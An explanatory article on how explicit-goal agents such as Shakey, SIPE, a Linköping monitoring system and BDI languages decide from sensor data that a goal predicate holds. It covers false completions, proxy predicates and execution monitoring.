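# Goal predicates and perception: how explicit-goal agents decide that a goal has been achieved

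## What a goal predicate is and what decides whether it holds

An explicit-goal agent is a program or robot that stores a description of the state of affairs its designers want, acts to bring that state about, and stops when it finds that the description fits. Researchers have built such agents since the late 1960s, when a team at Stanford Research Institute began work on the robot Shakey, and current ones often use large neural networks for part of the planning or perception. The description usually takes a logical form, made up of statements that are true or false, but sensors produce numbers, such as a camera's pixel values or the angle of a robot's elbow. Software has to decide from these numbers whether, for example, the cup is on the shelf, so in practice that software determines what the goal means.

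A predicate names a property or relation that is true or false of given objects. Clean(cup) ascribes a property to one object, and on(cup, shelf) ascribes a relation to two. A planner, the program that works out which actions to take, describes a situation by listing facts of this kind. With M objects, K one-place predicates and L two-place predicates, there are KM + LM² possible facts, so five objects, three properties and two relations give 65. A goal is a formula built from the same predicates and objects. For a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, the goal might be "on(cup, shelf) and not holding(cup)", and on and holding are then the goal predicates. Any situation that satisfies the formula achieves the goal, whatever else is true in that situation.

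Classical planners usually avoid listing 65 truth values by adopting the closed-world assumption: the list contains only the facts that hold, and any fact absent from it counts as false. This is harmless in a puzzle, because the programmer has put every true fact on the list. On a robot, however, a fact that is true but undetected also counts as false. Suppose the goal is that no object be on the table. If the vision software misses a cup on the table, or the camera is blocked, on(cup, table) never gets onto the list, so it counts as false and the robot wrongly concludes that the goal holds.

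The goal test is the check the agent uses to decide whether its goal condition holds. Given the list, the agent only has to look up two entries and combine them, so all the difficulty lies in producing those entries.

### Testing the observation instead of the world

G(w) is the truth value of the goal in the world state w. If the goal is to put a cup on a shelf, G(w) is true when the cup is on the shelf and the gripper has let go. The agent has no access to w. It has observations o, which may include everything its sensors have recorded so far, and a perception layer, which is everything between the sensors and the truth values, including detectors, filters, thresholds and learned classifiers. The perception layer is a function f from observations to truth values, called the labelling function. Programmers may write f by hand or train it on examples. The agent computes G(f(o)) and stops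 when it is true, although its designers wanted it to stop when G(w) is true.

Jetchev, Lang and Toussaint, in *Learning Grounded Relational Symbols from Continuous Data for Abstract Reasoning*, define a symbol as a predicate p paired with a classifier f that sets its truth value from geometric measurements. The predicate has no semantics without the classifier. For a two-place predicate, the classifier takes the measured relation between two objects, for instance the difference between their positions, and computes a score of the form exp(−d), where d is the squared distance from an ideal arrangement, scaled by a width in each dimension. The predicate is true when the score exceeds 0.5, which happens when d is below about 0.69. A relation such as "on" is therefore an ellipsoid in the space of relative positions. Moving a cup a millimetre across the ellipsoid's boundary changes the predicate's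 truth value, even though a person watching would not say that anything had changed.

Comparing what the agent computes with how things are gives four outcomes.

| | Goal holds in the world, G(w) true | Goal does not hold, G(w) false |
|---|---|---|
| **G(f(o)) true: agent stops** | correct stop | false completion |
| **G(f(o)) false: agent carries on** | missed completion | correct continuation |

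The two errors behave differently over time, because an agent typically runs its goal test repeatedly and the first positive result ends the task. Suppose the test wrongly returns "true" in 1% of the checks made while the cup is not on the shelf, and that these errors are independent. Over 100 checks, the chance of at least one false completion is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring three positive results in a row reduces this to roughly one in ten thousand and adds only a short delay. However, the reduction depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a badly calibrated camera wrongly locates the cup on the shelf, it will repeat the error however many positive results are required.

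An agent that fails to detect that it has achieved its goal can look again, so a brief error does little harm. But a persistent error can cause damage, since a robot that doesn't detect the cup on the shelf may reach for the shelf again and knock the cup off.

Some agent designs make this dependence explicit in their rules. In belief-desire-intention languages, for instance, an agent drops a goal once it believes the goal has been achieved.

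### Four ways for a predicate to go wrong

An agent's verdict on whether a goal holds can be wrong because of errors in perception, outdated observations, or a faulty goal formula. Several of the clearest illustrations come from outside robotics. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war, collects examples of computer systems that did what their programmers had told them to do and were still wrong about the world.

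A predicate is *misread* when it is well defined but the perception layer gets it wrong. For example, the cup stands on a table in front of the shelf, the cup and shelf overlap in the camera image, and the detector returns on(cup, shelf). Anyone could check this by walking round the table. Mistaking one cup for another is also a misreading if the goal concerned a particular cup. In one of Smith's examples, the number of Soviet missiles was definite, but an American missile-warning system got it wrong because a faulty chip put random digits into the count of missiles sighted.

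A predicate is a *stand-in* when its test measures something other than the intended condition. For example, a robot might count the cup as on the shelf once its gripper has opened at the shelf's coordinates, even if the cup has toppled off the edge. Smith's example is a traffic light that changes when a detector under the road registers metal. Drivers and engineers think of the detector as detecting vehicles, but it misses bicycles, which contain too little iron to trigger it.

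The line between a misread and a stand-in is not sharp, since every detector measures some proxy if examined closely. A usable rule is that a test is a stand-in if its verdict could be wrong even when the measured quantity is known perfectly. In Smith's most famous example, the classification depends on how the condition is described. On October 5, 1960, the early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. If the condition is described as "missiles approaching", the system misread it. But the system tested for echoes, and the radar really was receiving strong ones, so the test was a stand-in. This second reading is closer to Smith's own diagnosis, that the system's model of the world was too simple to include the moon.

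Stand-ins are hard to notice because a predicate's name describes the intended condition rather than the actual test. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized what he called wishful mnemonics, the habit of naming part of a program after the ability the programmer hopes it has. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, BELIEVE and GOAL as examples. McDermott's remedy was to rename the part something like G0034 and see whether one could still convince anybody that it had the ability. This works well on goal predicates. Suppose *on* is renamed p17, and p17(a, b) is true if the lower edge of a's outline lies within three centimetres of the upper edge of b's. The test doesn't check for support or contact, so a cup that the robot is still holding two centimetres above the shelf passes.

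A predicate is *out of date* when it was true at the time the agent recorded it and is false now. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf and stores that fact, and then someone takes the cup. When the goal test later checks the list of stored facts, on(cup, shelf) is still there, even though the perception layer made no mistake. Classical planners are prone to this by construction, because a fact stays on the list until one of the agent's own actions removes it, so the list doesn't reflect changes made by anyone else.

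A condition is *missing* when the goal omits something its author cared about. If the cup is on the shelf but lying on its side, dripping, the robot is right that On(cup, shelf) is true, but the person who wanted the shelf tidied won't be satisfied. Smith gives an arithmetic example. A programmer asks for a program that, given a number C, finds A and B whose product is C, and proves that the program does so. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the next version may return −1 and −14. For physical goals, there is no obvious end to the conditions one might have to add. Smith imagines a purchase contract for a refrigerator that specifies the right temperature range, power use under 200 watts and half a cubic metre of space inside. These conditions don't rule out a chilled plastic bag.

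Strictly, this last fault has nothing to do with perception. G(f(o)) equals G(w), and the table above lists the case as a "correct stop". It is a false completion only relative to a fuller goal G* that the goal's author had in mind but did not write down. It still belongs with the other faults because the author sees the same symptom, an agent that has stopped before the job is done. Better cameras fix misreads and fresher observations fix out-of-date facts, but neither helps when a condition is missing from the goal.

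### The symbol grounding problem

Whether a predicate has the right truth value is a smaller question than how a symbol inside a machine can mean anything at all, which philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the larger question the symbol grounding problem and gave it its standard form in his 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though codebreakers manage something similar by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. It would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because each meaningless string would lead only to other meaningless strings. Harnad argued that a computer that manipulates symbols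 by their shapes alone is in the same position as the first-language learner.

The usual reply was that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, for instance with a camera. Harnad thought that finding the right way to connect them was the whole difficulty. In his bottom-up proposal, the system first forms analogue copies of its sensory input, then learns detectors for the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything they could be confused with. The elementary symbols name the categories these detectors pick out, and the system combines them to form further symbols.

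In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of attempts, including Harnad's, against a strict requirement they call the zero semantical commitment condition. Designers may give the agent sensors, algorithms and computing power, but they may not pre-install meanings or supply them later from outside. All eight strategies they examined failed. They argue that Harnad's fails because a neural network that learns the category "four-legged animal" under supervision takes the category from whoever chose the training examples, and one that learns without supervision still needs built-in biases and someone to check whether its groupings make sense. They concluded that the problem remained open, but granted that such strategies may work perfectly well in actual machines.

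The roboticist Luc Steels took the opposite view in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He counted a symbol as grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier running on sensor data, for deciding whether it applies to an object. By that standard Shakey had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. But Steels agreed with the critics that Shakey's meanings came from its programmers, and he thought supervised learning had the same problem. He was persuaded by experiments in which robots made up their own categories and words. In one, a robot picks a colour sample, finds a category that distinguishes it from the other samples on the table, and names the category. A second robot then has to point to the right sample. Steels took the robots' rising success in such games as the objective test of his claim. Cangelosi, who also works on such robots, was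 less satisfied. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, he thought the step from symbols that point at things to symbols that relate to one another still needed the most research.

Much of this dispute can stay unresolved for goal predicates. A person who tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf wants the meaning to come from outside the agent, which Taddeo and Floridi count as a failure. Steels's standard is easy to meet and doesn't solve the practical problem, since a classifier that is wrong about the cup one time in five still grounds the symbol. From Shakey to the vision-language models of 2026, the recurring question is narrower: whether the predicate's truth value is right.

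### Anchoring

Anchoring is a more closely related subproblem in robotics. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined it as creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and percepts that refer to the same physical object, and split it into three functions: find, reacquire and track. The symbol here is a name such as cup-22, which the robot must keep attached to one cup while it moves, the light changes and people walk past. Kortenkamp, Beeson and Cassimatis (2010), in *Sensor-to-Symbol Reasoning for Embedded Intelligence*, give the example of an apple that is briefly hidden. When it reappears, the system should not create a symbol for a second apple, but it must do so if another apple appears elsewhere at the same time.

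In perceptual anchoring, engineers can adjust how long out-of-date facts persist. Coradeschi and Loutfi's *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* describes a system in which each tracked object has a "life" value that falls whenever the robot fails to perceive the object where it expects to. In a trial with garbage cans in a corridor, someone removed a can, and it stayed in the robot's records until its life value ran down and the system deleted it. Faster deletion would shorten this delay but would also erase objects that are only briefly hidden, and under the closed-world assumption every fact about an erased object becomes false. If a cereal box hid a cup on a shelf, the robot would then fail to recognize that it had achieved its goal of putting the cup there. Coradeschi and Loutfi say it is unclear when a system should forget an object, and call their own solution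 simple. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues instead classified the ways anchoring fails and had a mobile robot plan its own recovery, including sensing actions.

### What a proof can establish

A planner can prove mathematically that a sequence of actions ends with on(cup, shelf). Smith argued in 1985 that such a proof covers only the relation between a program and the model of the world in whose terms it was written. Logic and computer science have a precise theory of that relation, but Smith held that there was no theory at all of the relation between the model and the world. A "proof of correctness" shows that a program agrees with a specification, and since people write both in terms of the same model, he wanted to rename the result "relative consistency". The Thule software could have been proved correct in this sense even though its model left out the moon. Simulation has the same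 limit, because a simulator is also built from the model.

In the notation used above, the planner's proof covers G and the list of facts but not f. Verifying f would require a mathematical account, in terms of light, glass and camera optics, of what makes it true that a cup is on a shelf, and that account would be another model. The remaining option is to test the system where it will work, and Smith thought no one would sensibly accept a program without such testing.

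Smith also pointed out that a robot, unlike a theorem prover, acts, and that its actions can expose a bad model. His example is an industrial robot that forms a three-dimensional representation of a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt and reaches for it. Its claws close on the wheel only if the representation was accurate enough, and force sensors or a camera can detect whether they did. Smith said this kind of learning requires adequate sensors, a way to revise the model, and the chance to recover from small mistakes. A robot that has dropped a cup beside a shelf can usually try again if it checks, and Shakey's builders set out to make it check after each action.

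## Shakey and later plan-executing robots: checking whether an action worked

Shakey was a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera, an optical range-finder, touch-sensitive whiskers and a bar for pushing boxes. A stationary computer controlled it by radio. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on it from 1966 to 1972 and completed two versions. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main technical reports on the second, more capable version, which dates from 1971.

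The group decided at the start not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition and simplified the robot's surroundings instead. The objects were boxes and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. Regularly spaced overhead lights nearly eliminated shadows, and the group chose floor tiles with no markings the camera could detect. Even so, a program that checked the robot's path for obstacles raised false alarms when it first ran, because it picked up the texture of the tiles at steep camera angles.

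The group did work on execution monitoring, which means comparing the conditions expected under the plan, during and after each action, with what the robot observes. Judging how well this worked requires knowing where the robot's facts came from.

### How a fact got into Shakey's model

Shakey's model of the world was a list of logical statements, about 170 of them at the start of one set of experiments. INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) placed a box in the room with a clock on the wall, AT(BOX2, 26, 27) gave its coordinates in feet, and DAT(BOX2, 0.1) gave the probable error in those coordinates. With few exceptions, the action routines (programs for jobs such as going to a door or pushing a box) changed this list instead of reporting success or failure to the program that had called them. The calling program then inspected the list to decide what to do next. The designers chose this arrangement because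 errors mostly arose in low-level routines that could not deal with them, and passing every kind of error message upwards would have required code for a very large number of cases.

A fact such as NEXTTO(box, door), meaning that a box is next to a door, first came up during planning. Shakey's planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), described each action by its preconditions, the facts it would delete and the facts it would add. *Research and Applications*, the project's 1970–71 report by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, lists an operator, PUSH3, for pushing an object next to another object or a door. It deletes the object's old coordinates and every statement about what the object is next to, and adds NEXTTO(object, door), which is only a prediction during planning.

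When Shakey carried out the plan, the action routine had to update the model, and it relied mainly on touch and on counting motor steps. Shakey drove to a spot behind the box and rolled forward until one of its front whiskers made contact. If contact came within a set tolerance of the expected distance, the routine recorded that the robot was next to the box. Shakey then overrode the reflex that normally stopped it when a whisker touched something, and rolled forward by the planned push distance. Stepping motors drove the wheels in increments of 1/32 of an inch, so the software could calculate how far the robot had gone, and it updated the box's position to match. The push ended when the box came within a foot of its target or passed it, when the push bar met hard resistance, or when the whisker lost contact because the box had slipped off.

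Shakey did quite a lot of checking for 1971, but the sensors detected pressure and wheel movement, and the software inferred the rest. A whisker gave the same signal for any box it touched, so Shakey's record of being next to a particular box was reliable only if that box was roughly where the model had it.

The goal of the first planned experiment was BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), meaning that the second box should block a certain doorway. The BLOCK routine pushed the box in front of the door and then itself replaced the statement that the door was unblocked with the statement that it was blocked. To push the box, BLOCK called a general routine that allowed an error of 2 feet by default. According to the model, the doorway was 5 feet wide and the box at most 3 feet across. If BLOCK used this default, the box could end up 2 feet off centre and leave a gap of at least 3 feet, which was wider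 than Shakey's own 2-foot platform. So BLOCKED was a proxy for the condition that nothing could get through the door.

### When Shakey looked

Shakey's camera was normally off because it drew a lot of power, and the robot needed about ten seconds to switch it on and take a picture. Shakey usually took pictures when its position had become too uncertain. After every movement, a program increased the estimated error in the robot's coordinates. When the estimate exceeded what the current action could tolerate, Shakey photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb, worked out its own position, and reset the estimate. A similar routine could locate a box again during a push. Shakey also took a picture before moving through a room with unknown contents and after bumping into something unexpectedly.

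The estimated error grew only with the robot's own movements. If a visitor had moved a box three feet, the model would have kept the box's old coordinates and small estimated error until Shakey happened to detect the discrepancy.

The routine for locating an object depended heavily on the model. It pointed the camera at the object's position in the model, calculated where the boundary between wall and floor should appear, and erased everything above that line. It divided the rest of the picture into regions and scored them on area, shape, brightness and height in the picture to decide which was the floor. Then it picked the neighbouring regions most likely to be faces of the object, found the object's lower corners, and calculated their position by assuming that the object stood on the floor. The routine required the robot's position relative to the walls to be right to within about a foot,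 and the object to be roughly where the model placed it. It could therefore correct small errors in the model but could fail when the errors were large.

Shakey's software also relied on assumptions to identify the objects it found. The designers marked each room as known or unknown, and the software assumed that a known room contained no new objects. If Shakey located an object there, the software gave it the name of the nearest object already in the model. If Shakey bumped into something there, the software assumed that the boxes were where the model placed them and took a picture to correct its estimate of the robot's position. In an unknown room, the software added a new object to the model and assumed, "perhaps optimistically" in the words of the report, that Shakey could push it.

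The designers did anticipate one kind of out-of-date fact. If Shakey moved away from a box, the statement that it was next to the box was no longer true. They proposed storing such a statement with the basic facts it depended on, such as the robot's coordinates, and deleting it if any of those facts had changed by the time a program needed it. This handles changes the robot makes itself, but not changes the visitor makes, because his actions don't update the basic facts in the model.

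### PLANEX and the triangle table

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX, the program that carried out Shakey's plans. Fikes wanted it to skip any step that had become unnecessary, repeat any step that had failed, and ask for a new plan when the old one could no longer work. For this he used sets of facts he called kernels. The kernel before an action contains the facts that must hold at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed.

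PLANEX computed the kernels backwards from the end of the plan. The final kernel contains the facts that prove the goal. The kernel before each action contains the facts that prove that action's preconditions, plus any facts the next kernel requires that the action does not supply.

Suppose Shakey and a box are in room R1 and the goal is to have the box in room R2. With the action descriptions in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), the plan is to go to the box, push it to the door, and push it through. This example leaves out statements about which things are boxes, doors and rooms. Fikes treated stopping as a final, fictitious action whose precondition is the goal. He then arranged all the required facts in a triangular table, putting each fact in the row of the action that needs it and the column of whatever supplied it.

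| Needed for | Already in the model at the start | Supplied by "go to box" | Supplied by "push to door" | Supplied by "push through" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to box | robot in R1; box in R1 | | | |
| 2. Push to door | box in R1; box pushable; door joins R1 and R2 | robot next to box | | |
| 3. Push through | box in R1; box pushable; door joins R1 and R2; door open | | box next to door; robot next to box | |
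| 4. Stop | | | | box in R2 |

Each kernel is a rectangle in this table. The kernel before action 3 consists of rows 3 and 4 without the last column, which holds what action 3 will supply. It contains the facts that the box is in R1, pushable and next to the door, that the robot is next to the box, and that the door is open and joins the two rooms. The kernel before action 2 is the same, except that the box need not be next to the door yet. The final kernel is the bottom row, which here contains only the fact that the box is in R2.

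Before every action, PLANEX checked the kernels from last to first until it found one whose facts a theorem prover could prove from the model. It then carried out the action that follows that kernel. At the start of this plan, the final kernel fails because the box is in R1, the kernel before action 3 fails because the box is not next to the door, and the kernel before action 2 fails because the robot is not next to the box. The first kernel holds, so Shakey goes to the box. If every action works, PLANEX finds the kernel before action 2 on its next scan, then the kernel before action 3, then the final kernel, and returns "success".

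Suppose the box slips off the push bar halfway to the door, and the pushing routine deletes the fact that the robot is next to the box. On the next scan only the first kernel holds, so Shakey drives back to the box and tries again, without needing a special rule for slipping boxes. If Shakey reaches the door and finds it closed, no kernel holds. The final one fails because the box is still in R1, and the others fail because they all require the door to be open. PLANEX then calls STRIPS to find a short plan that will make any one of the kernels true, and the original plan can resume from that point.

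Proofs were slow, and the table let PLANEX avoid some of them, because a fact that appeared in several kernels needed testing only once. If the fact failed, PLANEX could rule out every kernel that contained it. The action routines below PLANEX worked in much the same way. A routine typically tested first whether its goal already held, then tested for less and less complete stages. By default, it gave up after trying the same step three times.

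Fikes stated that if a kernel's facts are true in the robot's environment, and the actions have the effects in their descriptions, the remaining steps will complete the task. But PLANEX tested whether those facts followed from the robot's model, not whether they were true in the environment. It treated the task as done when the facts in the final kernel followed from the model's list of statements, and the actions that were supposed to bring those facts about had usually contributed to that list.

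### Which errors acting could expose

Fikes illustrated PLANEX with a scenario that he expected Shakey to be able to handle. Shakey has to bring three boxes together, with B1 next to B2 and B2 next to B3. B1 is already next to B2, but the model has it in the wrong place, so the final kernel fails and Shakey sets off for the spot where the model places B1. On the way it bumps into a box that is not in the model, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box. It takes another route to the spot, touches nothing there, takes another picture and corrects the position of B1. The theorem prover can now derive that B1 is next to B2, and PLANEX skips the push it had planned.

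Here Shakey at first fails to recognize that part of the goal is already achieved, and it recovers because the mistake makes it act. If the mistake were reversed, so that the model had B1 next to B2 while B1 was really across the room, that half of the goal would pass the very first test. Nothing would send Shakey towards B1, so neither its whiskers nor its camera would check whether the box was there, and PLANEX would return "success" once the other half was done.

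A robot that wrongly records its goal as unachieved keeps moving and touching things, which tends to reveal the error, but one that wrongly records it as achieved stops and learns nothing more. Starting the scan from the goal is sensible because it avoids wasted work. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* describes this as "a rather optimistic bias", meaning that the robot might by luck be closer to the goal than expected. But this scan order also means that a false fact does the most harm in the final kernel.

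It is unclear how often Shakey took a goal to be achieved when it was not. Nilsson's collection gives the expected results of the 1971 experiments and adds that the group later ran and filmed them. In the first, people put an extra box in front of a door on Shakey's route. The robot was to photograph the box, add it to the model, note that it blocked the door, and reach its destination through another room with a different version of the same plan. The film shows that Shakey could recover from a surprise, but not how often it made false completions. The conditions were also favourable. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote that research until then had centred on single robots pursuing single goals in static environments. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) later called the robot, its surroundings and its tasks quite simple by the standards of the 1990s,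 but good enough to open up many of the core issues.

After Shakey, Nilsson (1985) thought the reasons for using triangle tables still held, and in *Triangle Tables* he proposed extending them into a general language for programming robots.

### SIPE: a monitor that starts from predicates

SRI's next well-known monitor, SIPE (System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring), improved the reasoning but left out the sensing. It could repair a plan while it was under way. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) used a mobile robot as his motivating example but assumed that new information would reach the monitor as predicates. He acknowledges in the abstract that this avoided "the difficult problem of how to generate those predicates" from sensor information.

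In exchange, SIPE could work out which steps of a plan a new fact affected, because its plans included the reasons for their steps. Suppose a plan is to fetch a cup from a table and put it on a shelf, and a message arrives that the cup is now on a chair. The robot was going to the table only to pick up the cup, so it no longer needs to go there. The monitor can insert a new goal of getting the cup from the chair, and the system then calls the planner as a subroutine to achieve it. A message that someone has switched off a lamp affects none of the steps, so the plan doesn't change. Wilkins developed a general set of such repairs and meant it to become the basis for a language in which people could specify how to recover from errors.

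A monitor like this catches any reported fact that conflicts with what the plan relies on, and it can infer consequences that nobody reported directly. It catches nothing without a report, though, and SIPE treats a false report like a true one. If SIPE is wrongly told that the cup is on the shelf, it has grounds to drop the remaining steps. The better it is at drawing conclusions, the more of the plan it will revise because of one false report. The monitor also doesn't protect against a badly defined predicate, such as an on(cup, shelf) that is true while the cup is still in the gripper.

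Leaving out perception was defensible, since replanning was difficult enough on its own. But a demonstration in which a person types in the new facts omits the errors that a camera would have introduced.

Ola Pettersson's 2005 survey, *Execution monitoring in robotics*, found that roboticists seldom studied monitoring for its own sake. People who worked on planning or control architectures usually added some monitoring as a small part of that work when they realised they needed it. Engineers in industrial control had studied the same problem thoroughly under the name fault detection and isolation.

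### Expecting an oven in the kitchen

At Örebro University in Sweden, Abdelbaki Bouguerra, Lars Karlsson and Alessandro Saffiotti looked for ways to check an action's result that went beyond testing the planner's own predicate. If a robot drives to the kitchen, the planned effect is in(robot, kitchen). A conventional monitor checks this by comparing the robot's estimated position with a map, but the robot used the same estimate to navigate. If the estimate is off by one room, the robot ends up in the wrong room and still passes the check.

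The Örebro group had the robot use general knowledge about the world to derive expectations that the plan did not mention. For example, a kitchen should contain an oven, so after trying to enter the kitchen, the robot can look for one. Whether it finds one is evidence about in(robot, kitchen) that doesn't come from the position estimate.

Detecting an oven is stronger evidence than failing to detect one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it is in the kitchen. Its detector reports an oven 80% of the time when there is one in the room, and 5% of the time when there is none. If it reports an oven, the probability that the robot is in the kitchen rises from 90% to above 99%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 65%, because the oven could be behind an open door. A sensible robot would then look from another angle before concluding that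 it was somewhere else. Under the closed-world assumption, the robot would take a single failure to detect the oven as proof that it was not in the kitchen.

The background knowledge has to be true of the building the robot is in. Some kitchens have a hob and no oven, and in a house with two kitchens, the wrong one also passes the test. For a goal such as on(cup, shelf), the robot can check for similar side effects. The gripper should be empty, the arm should carry less weight, and the cup should stay in place when the robot backs away. These checks use different sensors or happen at different moments, and a robot holding the cup just above the shelf would fail all of them.

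### A logical formula for a helicopter

In Linköping, also in Sweden, researchers used one logic for both planning and monitoring, then built the sensor processing to supply it with data. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes a modified Yamaha RMAX helicopter that carries three computers, satellite positioning, and video and thermal cameras. In the paper's scenario, based on a tsunami, several helicopters find injured people on the ground and then bring them food and medicine.

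A program called DyKnow does the step that SIPE left out, turning sensor data into values for predicates. It takes in streams of data from the sensors and other programs, then combines, filters and synchronises them in several steps. Image processing, for example, turns video and thermal images into a stream of coordinates for living beings. From such streams DyKnow builds a sequence of states, each containing the values of the predicates and quantities that the monitor needs. The monitor then checks logical formulas against this sequence. These formulas can refer to time, so they can require something to hold throughout a flight or to happen before a deadline.

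For a helicopter that has to carry a crate of medicine under its fuselage, the simplest requirement is "always attached(crate)". One wrong sensor reading would violate it, so a better requirement is that whenever the crate is not attached, it is attached again within two seconds.

Doherty and colleagues use a method called progression so that the monitor doesn't have to store a growing list of states and re-evaluate F on it every second. Progression rewrites the formula after each state so that it expresses only what the remaining states have to satisfy. A plain fact becomes true or false according to the current state. "Always P" becomes two requirements, P for the present state and "always P" for the future. "P by second n" becomes true if P holds now, becomes false if P doesn't hold and the deadline has arrived, and otherwise stays as it is. With one state per second, F changes as follows.

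| Second | attached(crate) in the state | What later states still have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | F |
| 1 | false | attached by second 3, and F |
| 2 | false | attached by second 3, attached by second 4, and F |
| 3 | false | nothing can satisfy it: violation |

If the state at second 3 had shown the crate as attached, both deadlines would have been met and only F would have remained. The monitor can discard each state once it has rewritten the formula, and it detects the violation as soon as F has definitely failed.

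F raises a false alarm only after three wrong readings in a row, whereas "always attached" raises one at the first. Requiring several positive results in a row makes a goal test safer for the same reason. However, F detects a real fall of the crate two seconds late, and it gives no protection when the camera has lost sight of the rope.

Formulas that require something to happen have the opposite weakness. "The crate is on the ground at the site within 60 seconds" becomes true at the first state that shows the crate on the ground, so a single misreading can wrongly satisfy it. A formula that begins with "always" cannot become true during the flight. It is either violated or still pending, so the absence of a reported violation means only that no state so far has broken the rule.

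DyKnow has to supply a value even when the data are late or missing. A program that uses it can specify how much delay to accept and how to calculate missing values. These settings can determine whether the monitor reports a failure. If DyKnow repeats the last reading, a crate that drops while the camera is blocked is still recorded as attached in every state, so the monitor doesn't detect the drop. If DyKnow treats missing readings as false, the crate is recorded as detached whenever the camera is blocked, even if it is still attached.

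Because the planner and monitor share one logic, software can extract some of the conditions to monitor from the action descriptions, so nobody has to write those conditions by hand. However, anything missing from the descriptions will also be missing from the extracted conditions. If the description of the delivery doesn't include the requirement that the crate land upright, the monitor won't check for it. The Linköping group tested the system in real flights and in simulations that ran on the actual on-board hardware, to show that the approach is feasible in practice.

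### Checking with a different sensor

All these monitors compare predicates with predicates. PLANEX compared the facts in a kernel with those in the model, SIPE compared incoming facts with the reasons behind a plan, and the Linköping monitor compares a formula with a state. If the planner and the monitor both get on(cup, shelf) from the same detector, a detector that confuses the shelf with the table behind it will give both the same wrong fact, and the monitor will confirm the planner's mistake each time it runs. More elaborate logic can smooth out brief errors, but it doesn't fix this problem.

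A second source of information helps if it tends to fail for different reasons. Shakey's whiskers provided this. Dead reckoning and the model predicted where the box would be, and if a whisker closed too early or not at all, the prediction was wrong. Shakey could then use its camera to find out why. In Örebro, the oven provided the same kind of check on the robot's position. On the helicopter, a force sensor on the hook would detect a lost crate even when the camera could not see the rope. Recent robots sometimes use a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to judge whether a step has succeeded. This adds a second interpretation, but if the model uses the same camera picture, a box that blocks the view affects both interpretations.

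A second source of evidence must also be relevant to the condition being checked. Shakey's whisker and wheel count could both indicate that it had pushed a box to within two feet of the middle of a doorway, but neither measured the gap left in the doorway. A picture from Shakey's camera might have shown the gap, but the BLOCK routine in SRI's reports only pushes the box and updates the model.

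## Belief-desire-intention languages: goals dropped when believed achieved

PLANEX stopped once it could prove the goal from Shakey's model. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) languages are a family of programming languages for software agents and robots. In these languages, the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) also deletes the goal once it follows from the recorded facts.

The BDI design draws on the philosophers Michael Bratman and Daniel Dennett. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, by Sardina and Padgham, describes an agent with a belief base of facts about the world, a list of pending events and goals, a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance, and a set of intentions, the plans under way. The interpreter repeatedly picks an event, finds a plan for it whose conditions follow from the beliefs, and carries out a step. "The agent believes clean(room1)"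 means only that this formula is in the belief base or follows from it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), describes beliefs as information that may be incomplete or incorrect.

### Goals to do and goals to be

Most early BDI languages treated a goal as a procedure to run. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues call this a goal-to-do and contrast it with a goal-to-be, a condition the agent has to make true. For example, drinking water is a goal-to-do, and not being thirsty is a goal-to-be.

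When an agent has a goal to reach some state (a "goal to be"), it needs a test for whether it has reached that state, and BDI languages run this test on the agent's belief base. A robot with the goal clean(room1) is finished when it believes clean(room1). It has to sweep again if it believes the floor is still dirty, and it can stop early if it learns that a person has already cleaned up. A robot that only has to run its sweeping routine is finished when the routine ends, even if the brush fell off at the start.

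### GOAL: a belief base and a goal base

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues built the language GOAL (Goal-Oriented Agent Language) around goals to be. The mental state of a GOAL agent is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩ of a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, which contain formulas of the same logical language. Σ must be consistent. A formula may be in Γ only if it is not a contradiction and does not follow from Σ. Anything that follows from a goal is also a goal, provided it meets the same two conditions. An agent whose goal is to have room1 and room2 clean therefore also has the goal clean(room1) until it believes that room1 is clean.

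When the agent executes an ordinary action, the interpreter computes the new belief base Σ′ and removes every goal that follows from it:

Γ′ = Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ ψ}

Apart from this, only two special actions, adopt and drop, change the goal base, and an agent cannot adopt a goal that it believes it has already achieved. Under the default policy, called blind commitment, the agent gives up a goal if and only if it believes the goal has been achieved. A programmer can override this policy with drop.

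A goal follows from Σ if it is stored there or can be derived from the facts and rules in it. If Σ contains the rule that a swept room is clean, the false belief swept(room1) makes the agent drop the goal clean(room1), although no sensor reported anything about cleanliness.

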